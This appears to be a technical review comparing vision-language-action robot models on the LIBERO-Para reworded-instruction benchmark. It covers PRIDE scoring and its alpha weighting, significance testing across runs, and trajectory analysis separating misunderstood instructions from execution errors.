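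Arora and colleagues describe CoBoVLA's 81.1% as the highest success rate reported on LIBERO-Para, but they limit that claim to their own protocol. Two months earlier, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* had reported 82.24% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, which was not trained on generated rewordings for the test. That result is provisional because the benchmark classes the run as a near-reproduction of the official set-up and excludes it from strict rankings. UnifoLM-VLA-0 has no published PRIDE score. It would match CoBoVLA's 78.5 if its overestimation were about 4.5%, half that of Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

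### Shifting the weight from grammar to keywords

All these scores use the default alpha of 0.5. When Kim and colleagues raised alpha from 0 (grammar only) to 1 (keywords only), the scores fell most steeply for OpenVLA-OFT, with slopes of −17.3 for the goal version and −18.7 for the mixed version. Assuming a linear change through the default scores, the goal version falls from about 67 to 50 and the mixed version from about 66 to 47.

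The steep slopes fit both versions' trouble with new object names. The plot's caption instead attributes the slopes to keyword weighting giving more credit to sentences the models already solve, but that would raise the scores rather than lower them.

Alpha also affects the ranking. X-VLA is 3.6 points behind OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) at the default alpha but overtakes it when alpha is 0.9 or higher. When alpha is 1, π0.5 (expert-only) closes the gap with VLA-Adapter. Kim and colleagues suggest that someone choosing a robot could set alpha to suit the place where it will work.

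The separate success rates are more useful for that choice. X-VLA leads OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) by 6.7 points on sentences that replace an object's name. That lead is easier to interpret than an overtaking point at 0.9, and it doesn't depend on word embeddings.

A full sweep is also unnecessary, because the two end scores determine every score in between:

PRIDE(α) = [α × k × P₁ + (1 − α) × t × P₀] / [α × k + (1 − α) × t]

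Here P₁ and P₀ are the scores at alpha 1 and 0, and k and t are the average keyword and structural distances of the test set (about 0.21 and 0.26 for LIBERO-Para). Publishing P₁ and P₀ would let readers choose how to weight the two distances.

### How firm the differences are

Kim and colleagues did not report how much their five runs varied, because they were interested in overall trends. Yin and Zhang report one run of the 4,092 rewordings for each configuration, and Arora and colleagues ran each rewording once.

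*IndustrialVLA-Bench* provides some of the missing data on how much success rates vary between runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.05 points for π0.5, 0.16 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and 1.52 for GR00T-N1.7. Some models' scores therefore change very little when the test is repeated, but the score from a single run of an unfamiliar model could be off by a point or two.

Those deviations don't include variation between training runs, because Yin and Zhang trained each configuration with one fixed seed. They also trained a version of π0.5 for twice as long, and its PRIDE score differs by only 0.1. That is some reassurance, but it isn't a repeat of the same training.

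Differences in protocol can matter more. On the original LIBERO-Goal sentences, Yin and Zhang report 72% for SmolVLA in one table and 92% in another, while Arora and colleagues measured 82.8%. Even on the same 100 starting positions, the two groups' results differ by nine points (92% and 83%). CoBoVLA may also have had an advantage over the other models, because Arora and colleagues collected extra training data from 20 of the 50 starting positions, and about 40% of their LIBERO-Para episodes begin from those positions. The effect is probably small, since excluding those positions lowers success on the original sentences only from 91.4% to 90.3%.

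The best comparison runs two models on the same sentences from the same starting positions. Yin and Zhang do this when they compare versions of one model, and they analyse the pairs with McNemar's test. The test ignores every episode on which both models succeed or both fail. It counts the b episodes where only the first succeeds and the c episodes where only the second does. If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is like a coin toss, so b and c should be similar. For large counts, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level if

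(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

Yin and Zhang use the exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly.

By this test, the 17-sentence difference between Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 with GSR means little. With b − c = 17, the result is significant only if the two models' outcomes differ on at most 75 of the 4,092 sentences, or 1.8%. Li and colleagues ran one OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice from the same 500 starting positions, and the outcomes of the two runs differed in 4% of episodes. The outcomes of two different models would surely differ on more than 75 sentences, so their success rates are effectively tied.

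McNemar's test counts every sentence equally, so it can't test a difference in PRIDE. A tester could instead randomly swap the two models' results on each sentence, repeat this many times, and count how often the PRIDE gap is at least as large as the real one. This requires both models' results for every sentence under one protocol, and nobody has published such a comparison for these two models.

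Both tests also treat the sentences as independent, so Yin and Zhang resample whole tasks for their confidence intervals. They draw ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score with all the rewordings of the chosen tasks. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

Confidence intervals can be much wider when tasks are resampled as well as episodes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA three rewordings at each step and carried out the action in which the model was most confident. This raised success by 10.0 points over using a single rewording. The 95% interval was 3.2 to 16.8 when they resampled only episodes and −1.6 to 22.0, which includes zero, when they also resampled tasks.

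In Yin and Zhang's small test on a physical robot, VLA-Adapter with GSR succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the original instructions and 12 of 30 with reworded ones. The whole difference came from one of the six tasks, picking up the leftmost cube, where it went from five successes in five trials to two. The unmodified model failed all 60 of its trials.

π0.5 with GSR leads Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by 1.2 points on PRIDE, and that lead could likewise come from a single task. Each task makes up about a tenth of the test, so a 12-point lead on one task and ties on the other nine would produce it. Ten tasks drawn at random with replacement would miss that task 35% of the time, and the lead would vanish. Yin and Zhang's table of PRIDE scores gives no uncertainty intervals, so the reversal is best treated as a tie on both measures.

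The larger gains from GSR are much better supported. GSR raised VLA-Adapter's success rate by 24 points under matched conditions, which requires improvement on at least three of the ten tasks. It raised SmolVLA's by 45 points, which requires improvement on at least five. CoBoVLA's eight-point PRIDE lead over π0.5 with GSR is too large to attribute to run-to-run variation. But the lead doesn't show that CoBoVLA has the better design, because the two models differ in protocol and in exposure to rewordings.

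### Why the robot failed

Neither score shows whether a robot failed because it misunderstood the instruction or because it made a mistake in the movement. Kim and colleagues analyzed gripper paths to try to separate these causes. They reduced each path to 50 positions and compared it with the average successful path using dynamic time warping, which matches points in order but allows for differences in speed. An arm that takes the right route slowly therefore stays close to the average.

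The table classes a failure as poor execution if its path is no more distant than the most distant successful path for that task, which is the limit Kim and colleagues use, and as a wrong plan if it is more distant. The last column adds the successes to the failures within the limit, which gives the share of episodes in which the arm took roughly the right route.

| Model | Failed near the usual path (% of episodes) | Failed far from it (% of episodes) | Far share of failures (%) | Roughly the right route (% of episodes) |
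|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | 1.6 | 33.7 | 95.5 | 66.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 1.8 | 22.2 | 92.5 | 77.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 4.2 | 49.5 | 92.2 | 50.5 |
| π0.5 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 91.6 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | 3.3 | 33.0 | 90.9 | 67.0 |
| X-VLA | 5.2 | 32.7 | 86.3 | 67.3 |
| π0.5 (expert-only) | 12.5 | 48.4 | 79.5 | 51.6 |

For every model, most failures were far from the usual path. Unlike PRIDE, the last column changes the ranking. π0.5 (expert-only) moves ahead of VLA-Adapter, and X-VLA moves ahead of both versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The vision-language part of π0.5 (expert-only) was left unchanged during fine-tuning, so the model may recognise the task more often than it can carry it out.

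The new ranking depends on where the limit is set, however. When Kim and colleagues lowered the limit to the distance that 95% of successful paths stay within, the near-path failures of π0.5 (expert-only) fell from 12.5% of episodes to 2.1%, and the original ranking returned. They tried three stricter limits and no looser ones. A stricter limit can only raise the share of failures that count as wrong plans, so these checks support their main finding less than they appear to. The original limit was already generous, though, and most failures still fell outside it.

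A path far from the usual one doesn't prove that the robot chose another task, because an arm that never moved would also count as having a wrong plan. CoBoVLA's codes give more direct evidence. When its language stage produced another task's codes, the robot carried out that other task in 175 of 181 episodes. Arora and colleagues attribute 59.7% of the model's failures on LIBERO-Para to misunderstood instructions. They estimate that success would rise from 81.1% to 91.3% if the language stage made no mistakes.

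The path also can't show where in the model the error arose. Yin and Zhang found signs that a model can retain information about which task was requested even when the robot fails. They took images from the start of episodes and recorded the movements that each model predicted for a reworded instruction. They then checked which of the ten original instructions produced the most similar movements. The closest match was the correct instruction 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% by chance. In full episodes with handwritten rewordings, the same models succeeded 56%, 7% and 90% of the time. SmolVLA's first movements therefore often matched the right task, even though it rarely completed it.

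The ten handwritten rewordings, such as "switch the stove on", nearly all keep the objects' names. The result may not extend to new names.

Yin and Zhang also treat their signal-swapping experiment on VLA-Adapter as proof that the task information survives, but it is weaker evidence than that because the replacement signal came from a run with the original instruction and so already contained the correct task. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by adding nothing from a run with the original wording. They used eight tasks to identify 32 directions in which rewording shifts the output of the model's language part, then removed those components from the output for the other two tasks. In a test of only 20 episodes, success rose from 55% to 90%, which suggests that the reworded signal did contain the task and that the movement generator could not use it.
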